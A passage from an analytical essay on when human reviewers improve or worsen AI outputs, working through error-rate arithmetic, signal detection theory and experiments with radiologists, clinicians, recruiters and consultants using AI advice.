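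Both reports discuss executives' mistakes at length, such as picking the wrong problem or buying the wrong tool, but neither measures how well reviewers did. A project could even fail because its reviewers were thorough. If they caught every error but took so long that the software saved no money, the company would be right to cancel the project, which would then count as an AI failure.

### Experiments on blame

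Incident reports and headlines depend on how people divide blame when they know only the outline of a case. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues studied this by asking people about invented crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in control and the other could step in, and each could be a human or a machine.

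In some stories, the driver in control was doing the right thing until the second driver took over and hit the pedestrian. Only the second driver had made an error, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. In other stories, the driver in control made the error and the second driver failed to step in. Both were at fault, and participants put less of the blame on the machine.

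The first kind of story resembles a reviewer's wrong override, and the second resembles a reviewer missing the AI's mistake. If the result carries over to reviewers, people judge wrong overrides fairly evenly but are too hard on reviewers for the errors they miss, or too easy on the AI that made them. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would under-react to faulty software for the same reason, and thought regulators should set the safety standards rather than leave them to the courts.

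People don't always blame machines less than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in the same kinds of situation. Participants took the difficulty of the situation into account, but they blamed the automated cars more, including in situations that were harder for a machine. People may blame a machine less only when there is also a human to blame.

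Both studies used short written stories about cars that few participants are likely to have ridden in. Driverless taxis are now common in several American cities, and people who use them may judge them differently. The Austin incident would make a good test. Researchers could give people the NTSB's account but tell half of them that a second computer, not a person in Michigan, had answered "No". The 2020 result would still hold if people told about the human operator blamed the operator more than the others blamed the second computer, and blamed Waymo's car less than the others did.

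## When a reviewer removes more errors than they add

A hospital deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to know how many failures it would have with and without them. It can calculate this from three rates. The AI's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong.

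After review, two kinds of error remain: AI errors that the reviewer missed, and correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled. Together they give an error rate of

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without a reviewer the error rate is simply *e*. The reviewer therefore helps if they fix more than they spoil, which means that *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

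A reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 5% of correct ones reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than 11.1% of the time. If the AI gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer fixes 80 of those and spoils 40 of the other 800, so errors fall to 160. If a better AI gets only 50 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 20 and spoils an average of 47.5 of the other 950, so errors rise to 77.5. This happens because the better AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil.

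Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time relies on this arithmetic, which is sound. But the threshold depends on the ratio of *f* to *c*, so a reviewer who rarely spoils correct outputs can stay useful even as the AI becomes very accurate. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils one correct output in 1,000 helps until the AI's error rate falls below about 0.25%.

A reviewer who misses most errors can still remove more than they add. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If the AI got 5% of drafts wrong, physicians who caught 30% of those would still reduce errors as long as they introduced errors into fewer than about 1.6% of the correct drafts.

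### Why the reviewer's share of failures misleads

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer corrects 90% of its errors but introduces errors into 5% of its correct outputs. Of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 100 wrong. The reviewer misses 10 of those and introduces errors into 45 of the 900 correct outputs, which leaves 55 errors. Removing the reviewer would raise the total to 100, even though an investigator who traced each of the 55 errors would rightly attribute 45 of them, or 82%, to the reviewer.

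The earlier reviewer, who raised errors from 50 to 77.5, made only 61% of the errors that remained, yet that reviewer should be removed and the one who made 82% should stay. Catching more AI errors can even raise a reviewer's share. If the reviewer with the 82% share caught every AI error but still spoiled 45 correct outputs, they would have made all the remaining errors, and removing that reviewer would more than double the total. The share of failures that reviewers cause therefore can't show whether removing the reviewers would help.

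A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still remove more errors than they add. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and always replaces the AI's answer with their own. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will fix 80% of its errors and spoil 20% of its correct answers, so they help only if the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time. A doctor with the same ability who overrules the AI only when they are sure could improve the results of an AI much more accurate than they are.

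Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, discusses a possible example of the first kind, an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess job applications. By Collins's reading, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and 74.4% with one that was right 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua argued that a good AI made recruiters careless. Collins replies that if they had been careless enough to accept every AI recommendation, they would have scored 85%.

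### Counting harm and cost

So far every error has counted the same. Let *M* be the harm from an AI error that gets through, *I* the harm from an error that the reviewer introduces, and *k* the price of reviewing one case, all in the same units. Review is then worthwhile if

*ecM* > (1 − *e*)*fI* + *k*

The reviewer who raised errors from 50 to 77.5 can still reduce total harm. If a wrong override does 1 unit of harm and an AI error does 10, the AI alone causes 500 units. With the reviewer, the 30 missed errors cause 300 units and the 47.5 introduced errors add 47.5, for a total of 347.5. Review is worthwhile if preventing 152.5 units of harm is worth more than the expense of checking all 1,000 cases.

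Sheridan and Parasuraman took this approach in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), which proposed choosing between a person and a machine by weighing how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how serious those mistakes are, and how likely a failure is.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) applies similar reasoning to software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worth its cost only if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that the item is still wrong after review, *k* is the cost of a check and *L* is the cost of an error. If a wrong amount costs $100, a check costs $2 and 3% of checked amounts are still wrong, the firm should check any amount that the software has less than a 95% chance of reading correctly. For a field where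 an error costs $10, the cut-off drops to 77%. A firm could therefore check the payment total but not the product description. Lonkar also wants firms to record how often reviewers change correct outputs.

A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can still be worthwhile if they catch rare but grave errors. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 prescriptions. In 99 of them it picks a slightly inferior drug, and in one it orders a fatal dose. A pharmacist never notices the inferior drugs but catches nine in ten fatal doses. The pharmacist also swaps the right drug for a slightly inferior one in 1% of the correct prescriptions, which adds 99 errors. Errors roughly double, and accuracy falls from 99% to 98%. Leaving aside the pharmacist's pay, the review is worthwhile if a fatal dose is more than 110 times as bad as a slightly inferior drug, and nearly everyone would agree that it is.

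These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the pharmacist never introducing a fatal dose. If the pharmacist introduced one in every 10,000 prescriptions, they would add slightly more fatal doses than they removed. Anyone who defends a reviewer for preventing rare disasters therefore needs to know how often the reviewer causes them.

### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

A reviewer who becomes more willing to overrule the AI will usually fix more of its errors but also spoil more of its correct outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates this willingness from the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treating inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signal.

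The usual measure of this ability is sensitivity, or *d′*, which equals *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*). The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who overrides wrong and correct outputs at the same rate has a sensitivity of 0 and does no better than chance at telling them apart. The three reviewers below all have a sensitivity of 2 and differ only in how readily they override. The figures assume that every override of a wrong output corrects it.

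| Willingness to override | Catch rate | False-override rate | Helps if AI error rate exceeds | Errors after review if AI makes 50 in 1,000 | Errors after review if AI makes 200 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 84% | 16% | 15.9% | 159 | 159 |
| Low | 50% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 47 | 118 |
| Very low | 16% | 0.13% | 0.8% | 43 | 169 |

With the better AI, the reviewer most willing to override it triples the number of errors, while the other two slightly reduce the number. A manager who saw only the 159 errors might replace that reviewer with software, although asking them to override less often would be enough.

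*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for how strong the evidence of an error should be before a reviewer overrides the AI. It multiplies the odds that the output is right by how much a wrong override matters, then divides by how much a missed error matters. If the AI is right 95% of the time and both mistakes matter equally, the threshold is 19, so the reviewer should override only if what they see is at least 19 times as likely with a wrong output as with a correct one. If a missed error matters 19 times as much as a wrong override, the threshold drops to 1.

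In theory, a reviewer with any ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones can avoid making the AI's results worse by overriding only in the clearest cases, though the review still takes time. In practice, reviewers seldom know the AI's error rate or how well they spot its errors, so they can easily override too often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found in ten sets of experimental data that people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, which suggests that they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

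*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that average accuracy can hide a change in reviewers' willingness to override the AI. With the better AI, the two more reluctant reviewers in the table leave nearly the same number of errors, but one catches three times as many of the AI's mistakes as the other. A hospital worried about a rare fatal dose would have good reason to prefer that reviewer, even though they leave slightly more errors in total.

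### Rare errors and hurried reviewers

The examples so far have kept *c* and *f* the same while the AI improved, but real reviewers may behave differently as errors become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. In each comparison, the target was present about half the time in one condition and much less often in the other. When targets were rare, people were far more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell a target from anything else did not clearly change. In some experiments, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Professional searchers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

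If people treat AI errors the same way, a better AI will lower both the catch rate and the false-override rate. That would weaken Emanuel's argument, which assumes a constant false-override rate, and support Brandwine's worry that reviewers stop noticing errors. But smaller studies in the collection tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals published the most striking results. The effect was also stronger when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right, but many reviewers never find out.

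Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, studied a task closer to actual review. They asked people to find a letter T among similar shapes, with help from a mock AI that drew a box around its answer. The AI was right between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on the group. People could see when the box held the wrong letter just by looking inside it, but those with the most accurate AI overlooked this more often than those with the least accurate one.

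Adding reviewers may not help with rare errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because each student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to identify it. When 25% of the cells were cancerous, the majority vote did better than individual students.

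Workload also changes the catch rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer with ten minutes per case will catch 86% of errors, and one with a single minute will catch 18%. If both also spoil 2% of correct outputs, the first reviewer helps when the AI is wrong more than 2.3% of the time, and the second helps only when it is wrong more than about 10% of the time. A hurried reviewer might make fewer changes overall and so spoil fewer correct outputs, which would narrow the gap.

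In Lijo's model, workers should check less as the AI improves. In one example, an error takes ten minutes to repair if the worker finds it and ten hours to deal with if nobody does. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of the AI's drafts are wrong. A worker who knows the AI is wrong 10% of the time should check for about 12 minutes and will catch about 92% of errors. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, they should check for less than a minute and will catch about 15%. Either way, 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error, so the better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate. The model leaves out correct drafts that the worker spoils. Including them would raise the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile.

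A firm can't easily tell when its AI has become good enough to leave unchecked. Lijo calculates that a firm would have to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. For a limit of 0.1%, Lonkar puts the number at about 2,995, or more if the documents resemble one another. Keeping reviewers alert may also become more expensive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

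### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes

The catch rate depends on the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, which may be quite different from their overall accuracy. Suppose a doctor can diagnose 80% of a clinic's patients correctly, and the AI misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the doctor knows the right diagnosis for about 80 of those 100. If the same patients are hard for both, the doctor may know it for only 30. Their catch rate then can't exceed 30%, however carefully they check, even though their overall accuracy is still 80%.

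In a study by Berger and colleagues, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer settled disagreements between the AI and a first person. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong, so the cases the AI got wrong were apparently hard for people too.

Reviewers who notice an AI's error can't always correct it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected the AI's wrong suggestions on a set of hard questions got the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may have dozens of others to choose from.

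The AI's advice can also make people repeat its mistakes. When Matzen and colleagues' mock AI failed to mark a T, people found it less often than people who searched without AI. Testing reviewers without the AI would therefore have overestimated how many of its misses they would catch when using it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an automatic alarm as two imperfect detectors whose errors partly overlap. They found that the best alarm setting for the machine alone wasn't the best for the pair, and that designers could do much better by taking the operator's workload into account.

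Even good AI advice can mislead a reviewer who already has the information behind it. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection because of a blood test, and the AI suggests the same diagnosis because of the same test. A doctor who treats the AI's suggestion as separate evidence counts the test twice and becomes too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that this mistake can make a person do worse with AI than without it, although an ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information.

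In one model, the best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, the person and the AI do best together until the AI becomes much stronger, after which the AI does better alone. With a large overlap, the combination is never best, and the organisation should switch directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, a stronger AI and the person do better together than either does alone, and an even stronger AI does best alone.

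The AI working alone eventually performs best in all three cases, but only because Amin and colleagues assume that it keeps improving while people get no better at using its advice. A doctor who learned to ask which test the AI had relied on would avoid counting that test twice, and could remain useful for longer.

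## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Mathematical models can show that a person and an AI might do worse together than the AI alone, but experiments are needed to measure how often they do. For a 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. Emanuel and his co-authors cite this review in support of autonomous AI. Vaccaro and colleagues went through 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. These contained 106 experiments and 370 results.

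### The pooled results

Some of these experiments counted correct answers, while others counted errors or graded the quality of the work. To put them all on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*. This is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

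*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, and *s* is the standard deviation of the two groups taken together. Small samples tend to exaggerate differences, and *J*, which is slightly below 1, corrects for this. With 20 people in each group, *J* is 0.98.

If doctors' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.64 means that doctors with AI score 6.4 points higher on average than doctors without it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with AI would score higher than about 74% of doctors without it.

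In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published an update that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first review. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers, reading them and extracting the numbers.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Together, compared with people alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
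| Results behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Together, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |
| Results behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

Both reviews found that AI helps people, but people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Chance could easily explain why the combination looks worse in the update than in the first review, because the margins of error overlap so much.

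In the update, the 171 results that include AI alone come from only 54 experiments. Researchers who test the AI alone may be studying unusual tasks, perhaps ones where they expect it to do well. Eight of the 54 experiments had results very different from the rest. Without them, the −0.35 shrinks to −0.20, still clearly below zero.

The 0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI. This pattern can appear when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although another test for missing studies found none.

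The agents could also have made mistakes. A model from a different company rechecked random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. The researchers also checked 30 papers themselves at each stage. Checks this small could miss a fair number of errors, but only a lot of errors would reverse a result that the 2024 review had already found by conventional methods.

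A bigger problem is how much the experiments disagree. A statistic called *I*² estimates how much of the variation between results comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. For the comparison with the better of the two, it was 97.7% in 2024 and 93.8% in 2026, so nearly all of the variation is real. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own reviewers will do what the average reviewer did. People were very good at classifying birds, for example, but did badly with fake hotel reviews.

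### When the better of the two is the person

The negative figures don't show that people and AI together do worse than AI alone. The −0.23 compares the combination with the better of the two working alone, which in many experiments was the person. It therefore doesn't establish the statement in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article about the 2024 review, that the combination "did not perform better than the baseline of AI on its own".

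Suppose a doctor alone is right 85% of the time, an AI alone 70% and the two together 80%. The combination is five points less accurate than the doctor alone, so it pulls down the average when combinations are compared with the better of the two. Removing the doctor would still lower accuracy by ten points. The sensible change here would be to remove the AI, which would raise accuracy to 85%.

The 2024 review splits the experiments by whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54), and better than either alone where people were stronger (*g* = 0.46). In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of them resembled human review.

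The −0.54 figure is good evidence for Emanuel's claim, which he limits to tasks where AI already beats people. It probably overstates the loss a little, because some experiments used as few as 15 different items. On a test that short, an AI can beat people partly by luck, and the combination is then compared with that lucky score.

The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI lowered performance on decisions, where they chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). It seemed to improve performance when they wrote or designed something (*g* = 0.19), but that gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

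Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident the AI was, made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 update, people who saw explanations gained more from AI. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so a few would probably look important by chance.

Thomas Malone, one of the researchers behind both reviews, told MIT Sloan that giving up on combining people with AI would be the wrong lesson, and that companies need to learn which combinations work. His co-author Michelle Vaccaro said companies tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements perform. A company that took her warning seriously would first test its own reviewers against the AI alone.

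### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Averages can't show why people override the wrong outputs. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated this by measuring how radiologists changed their minds. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients.

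The radiologists assessed some X-rays without AI help and others with the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was. Sometimes they also got the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI never saw. For each condition they gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues treated the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

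The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't make them more accurate on average, even though they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. This improvement is small, but it supports the view that reviewers can contribute information the AI lacks.

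On average, the AI's advice didn't help the radiologists, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The advice made them more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave a middling one. Radiologists who had been sure that nothing was wrong also tended to do worse after seeing the AI's estimate.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to each radiologist's estimates with and without AI:

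log(odds with AI) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(odds without AI)

*L* is how many times more likely the AI's output would be if the patient had the condition than if they didn't. An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence and their own, so *b* and *d* would both be 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence an estimated quarter of its full weight (*b* = 0.26) and their own opinion nearly all of its weight (*d* = 0.88).

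Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a condition, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives an output that is eight times as likely if the patient has the condition as if they don't. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the odds should rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist's estimate would rise only to about 34%.

However, giving the AI too little weight can't explain why its advice sometimes did harm. Someone who makes only that mistake still adjusts in the right direction, though not far enough, and so does better than they would without the AI.

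The harm seems to come from a second mistake, the double-counting that Amin and colleagues described mathematically. The AI's estimate was based on the same X-ray the radiologists were reading, but they treated it as independent evidence. Suppose 5% of patients have a condition, and the AI puts this patient's chance at 30%. Because 30% is well above 5%, the radiologist raises their own estimate. But if the radiologist had already noticed the faint shadow behind the AI's estimate and thought it was 50% likely to be serious, the AI's 30% might be a reason to lower their estimate.

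Agarwal and colleagues calculated that anyone who ignored this overlap would move their estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI's advice moved the radiologists' estimates 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. In another 25.1%, where the model predicted that the advice would help, it moved them 9.5 points closer. In the rest, where the model did not clearly predict help or harm, it moved them 3.2 points further away, so the average effect across all readings was close to zero.

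This is the most convincing account of why people make poor use of good advice. It predicts where the advice should help and where it should hurt, and the radiologists mostly behaved as predicted. The results also held when Agarwal and colleagues defined the right answer in several other ways. But the weights are averages, and radiologists varied a lot, with about 48% doing better with AI.

The AI is also old, dating from 2019, and works only from the image. A radiologist would have less to add to a current system that read the patient's history as well. Even this old system did better alone than with a radiologist when it was confident that a condition was absent. Radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain, which is an argument for dividing the cases between them rather than removing radiologists altogether.

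### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The radiologists' AI worked equally well throughout. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied whether doctors would notice if an AI broke down. They asked 48 people to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 of them were final-year medical students.

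Participants saw an AI recommendation for each recording and had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had set the recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right in 90% of the first ten cases, then 60%, then 50%, and were all wrong in the last ten. In those last ten, the sound wave shown on the screen also didn't match the sound, which gave participants another sign that something had failed.

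The participants were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. All ten of the AI's recommendations in the last block were wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants caught 58% of its errors and weren't following it blindly. But as the AI got worse, their accuracy fell below what people achieved by listening without its help.

Participants also rejected good advice. In the first block, the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, nine points more than the participants. The published averages don't show exactly how many of the AI's correct recommendations participants rejected in that block, but the share must be between about 10%, if they missed all of its errors, and about 21%, if they caught them all.

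Only six of the 48 people mentioned after the experiment that the AI had got worse, though 18 said it had become less reliable when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. Their average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, still slightly above the midpoint when the AI was wrong every time.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout, but these participants became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues plausibly suggest that participants may have doubted themselves more than an AI with a reported accuracy of 96%.

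Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't make people more willing to stick to it. In the last block, people who committed first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that AI agents ask for the user's view before showing their own. This result is some evidence against relying on that, at least for quick yes-or-no judgements.

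Participants did worse than the AI alone in the first block, which opponents of human review could cite, and better in the other three, which supporters could cite. They lost about nine points when the AI worked well and saved 58 when it failed completely. If those were the only two possibilities, reviewers would reduce errors overall only if the AI failed completely in more than about one case in eight. No hospital should leave a broken system running for that large a share of its cases. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers can track an AI's results across many patients, so they are better placed to notice a failure than a doctor treating one patient.

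The experiment has a few limitations. The blocks always came in the same order, so people may have done worse at the end partly because they were tired. The mismatched picture in the last block may have confused them instead of warning them. A classifier that is always wrong is also much worse than a coin toss, and real faults are usually less extreme and so harder to notice.

### Mammograms

Radiologists don't always give AI too little weight. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

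Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. When the AI was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists usually either accepted its error or made a different one.

The same figures show that radiologists also rejected good suggestions. The very experienced ones gave the wrong rating to about 18% of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. The supposed AI was right on 70% of the 40 mammograms. If each group's accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions is weighted by how often each occurred, the very experienced radiologists would have scored about 71% overall and the least experienced about 62%. Review by the very experienced radiologists would therefore have been about as accurate as accepting every suggestion, while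 review by the least experienced would have been less accurate.

The AI's suggestions were wrong far more often than a useful product's would be. With a better AI, even the very experienced radiologists would have lowered accuracy if they had behaved the same way, but they might well have behaved differently.

### Professionals with better and better models

In these medical experiments people reviewed one kind of AI, while *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) compared 13 language models. Merali randomly gave each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of the models or no AI. They then completed tasks typical of their work, such as revising a report on a company's expansion plans or analysing a test of two versions of a product. Experienced professionals in the same field graded the results on a seven-point scale.

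This is the experiment that Fuqua summarised. For the comparison with AI alone, Merali used only tasks that didn't require outside software, and had the models' own answers graded on the same scale. The models' average grade rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them.

The weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and people using them reached about 4.3, which is synergy. The strongest models scored between 5 and just above 6 alone, but people using them also reached only about 4.3. Because only the model changed, and not the tasks or the grading, this is better evidence than the pooled reviews that a reviewer can go from useful to harmful as the AI improves.

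Merali describes the human contribution to the strongest models' work as destructive. That may be too strong, because nobody observed people making an excellent draft worse. Participants worked with a chatbot and decided what to ask it, whereas the AI-alone answers came from giving the model the task directly. Some may have asked for help with one paragraph and never seen the complete answer the model could have written. If so, the fault lay in how they used the AI, and a reviewer given the finished draft might have left it alone.

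Laziness is a less likely explanation. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and a $15 bonus if it scored at least 5. With one of the strongest models, they could usually have earned the bonus by pasting in its complete answer, which would also have been the quickest way to finish. Perhaps they thought their changes were improvements, or felt they ought to contribute something.

Merali found no sign of a trend, but the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest improvement with stronger models. It divided participants among 13 models and a group without AI, so each model had only around 40 users on average, and fewer on the tasks in this comparison.

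An earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reported that in an experiment with 300 professional translators, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in the model's computing power. Translation may be easier to check, because a translator can compare each sentence with the original. So people don't always prevent a stronger model from improving the results, although these gains don't show whether the models would have done even better alone.

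In the 2025 experiment, each year of progress in the models did at least cut the time people took on a task by about 8%.

### Recruiters who stopped reading

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua proposes that people check AI's work less carefully as it gets better. For example, suppose a recruiter who reads a whole application always judges it correctly, but finds the effort worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the recruiter reads every application and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the recruiter accepts its advice without reading the applications and gets 5% of the decisions wrong, so the better AI leads to worse decisions.

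The result depends on the assumption that a person who makes an effort is always right. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were right only about 72% of the time without AI, so a recruiter who read every application and trusted their own judgement would do worse than either AI. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the model leaves out the cases Emanuel worries about, in which an overconfident person overrules a more accurate AI.

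Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, based only on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI, and the rest had an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate it was, and practised with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted. They had to click to open each part of an application, so he could measure how much they read.

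Recruiters with the 85% AI read less, spent less time and followed the AI's advice more often than those with the 75% AI. They were also less accurate on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. But Collins worked out that the two groups did about equally well on the decisions alone.

Collins's figures also imply that the recruiters with the better AI rejected correct advice on at least a tenth of the applications. They seem to have read less and still overruled the AI when they chose to. The 75% AI harmed results less only because it gave recruiters correct advice less often, so they had less of it to reject.

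Some experienced recruiters also thought for themselves when the AI was always right. This habit helped them with the weakest AI, but with the perfect one it made them perform worse than inexperienced recruiters.

Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would again find a difference in accuracy between the two main groups. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and only after Dell'Acqua adjusted for other factors. The instructions also differed in more than the percentage. One group read that the AI had been "performing very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that it had been "performing well" and made "some mistakes". This wording could have affected how hard people worked. Collins is more confident about the results for time and effort, which fit what Brandwine says about people who approve an AI agent's actions all day.

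### Opposite faults

These experiments seem to contradict each other, since the chest radiologists trusted the AI too little and the mammogram readers, also radiologists, trusted it too much. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Dratsch and colleagues focused mainly on what happened when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and in those cases misplaced trust can only mean trusting the AI too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI across all their cases, whether it was right or wrong.

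The AI's reputation probably also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. The mammogram readers first saw ten correct suggestions from their AI, and the people listening to heart sounds had read that theirs was 96% accurate. But the chest radiologists, who had read that their AI performed about as well as radiologists and had looked at 50 examples of its work, still gave it too little weight.

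The same people often made both mistakes, rejecting correct AI advice and accepting wrong advice. Participants in the heart-sound experiment rejected at least a tenth of the correct recommendations while the AI was working, then accepted 42% of the wrong ones when it failed. The mammogram readers went wrong on about a fifth of the cases where the AI's suggestion was correct and on most of those where it was incorrect. Both groups were bad at telling which outputs were wrong, rather than generally too trusting or too distrustful, so telling them to trust the AI more or less would mostly have traded one kind of error for the other.

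Emanuel's worry about doctors who reject good advice fits how the chest radiologists behaved, and Brandwine's worry about people who stop checking fits the recruiters' reading habits. Neither experiment justifies assuming that reviewers in another job will fail in the same way.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

The 2024 review included only experiments with tasks that a person and an AI could each do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this excludes work that neither could do without the other. Researchers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to score, which may be the easiest to automate.

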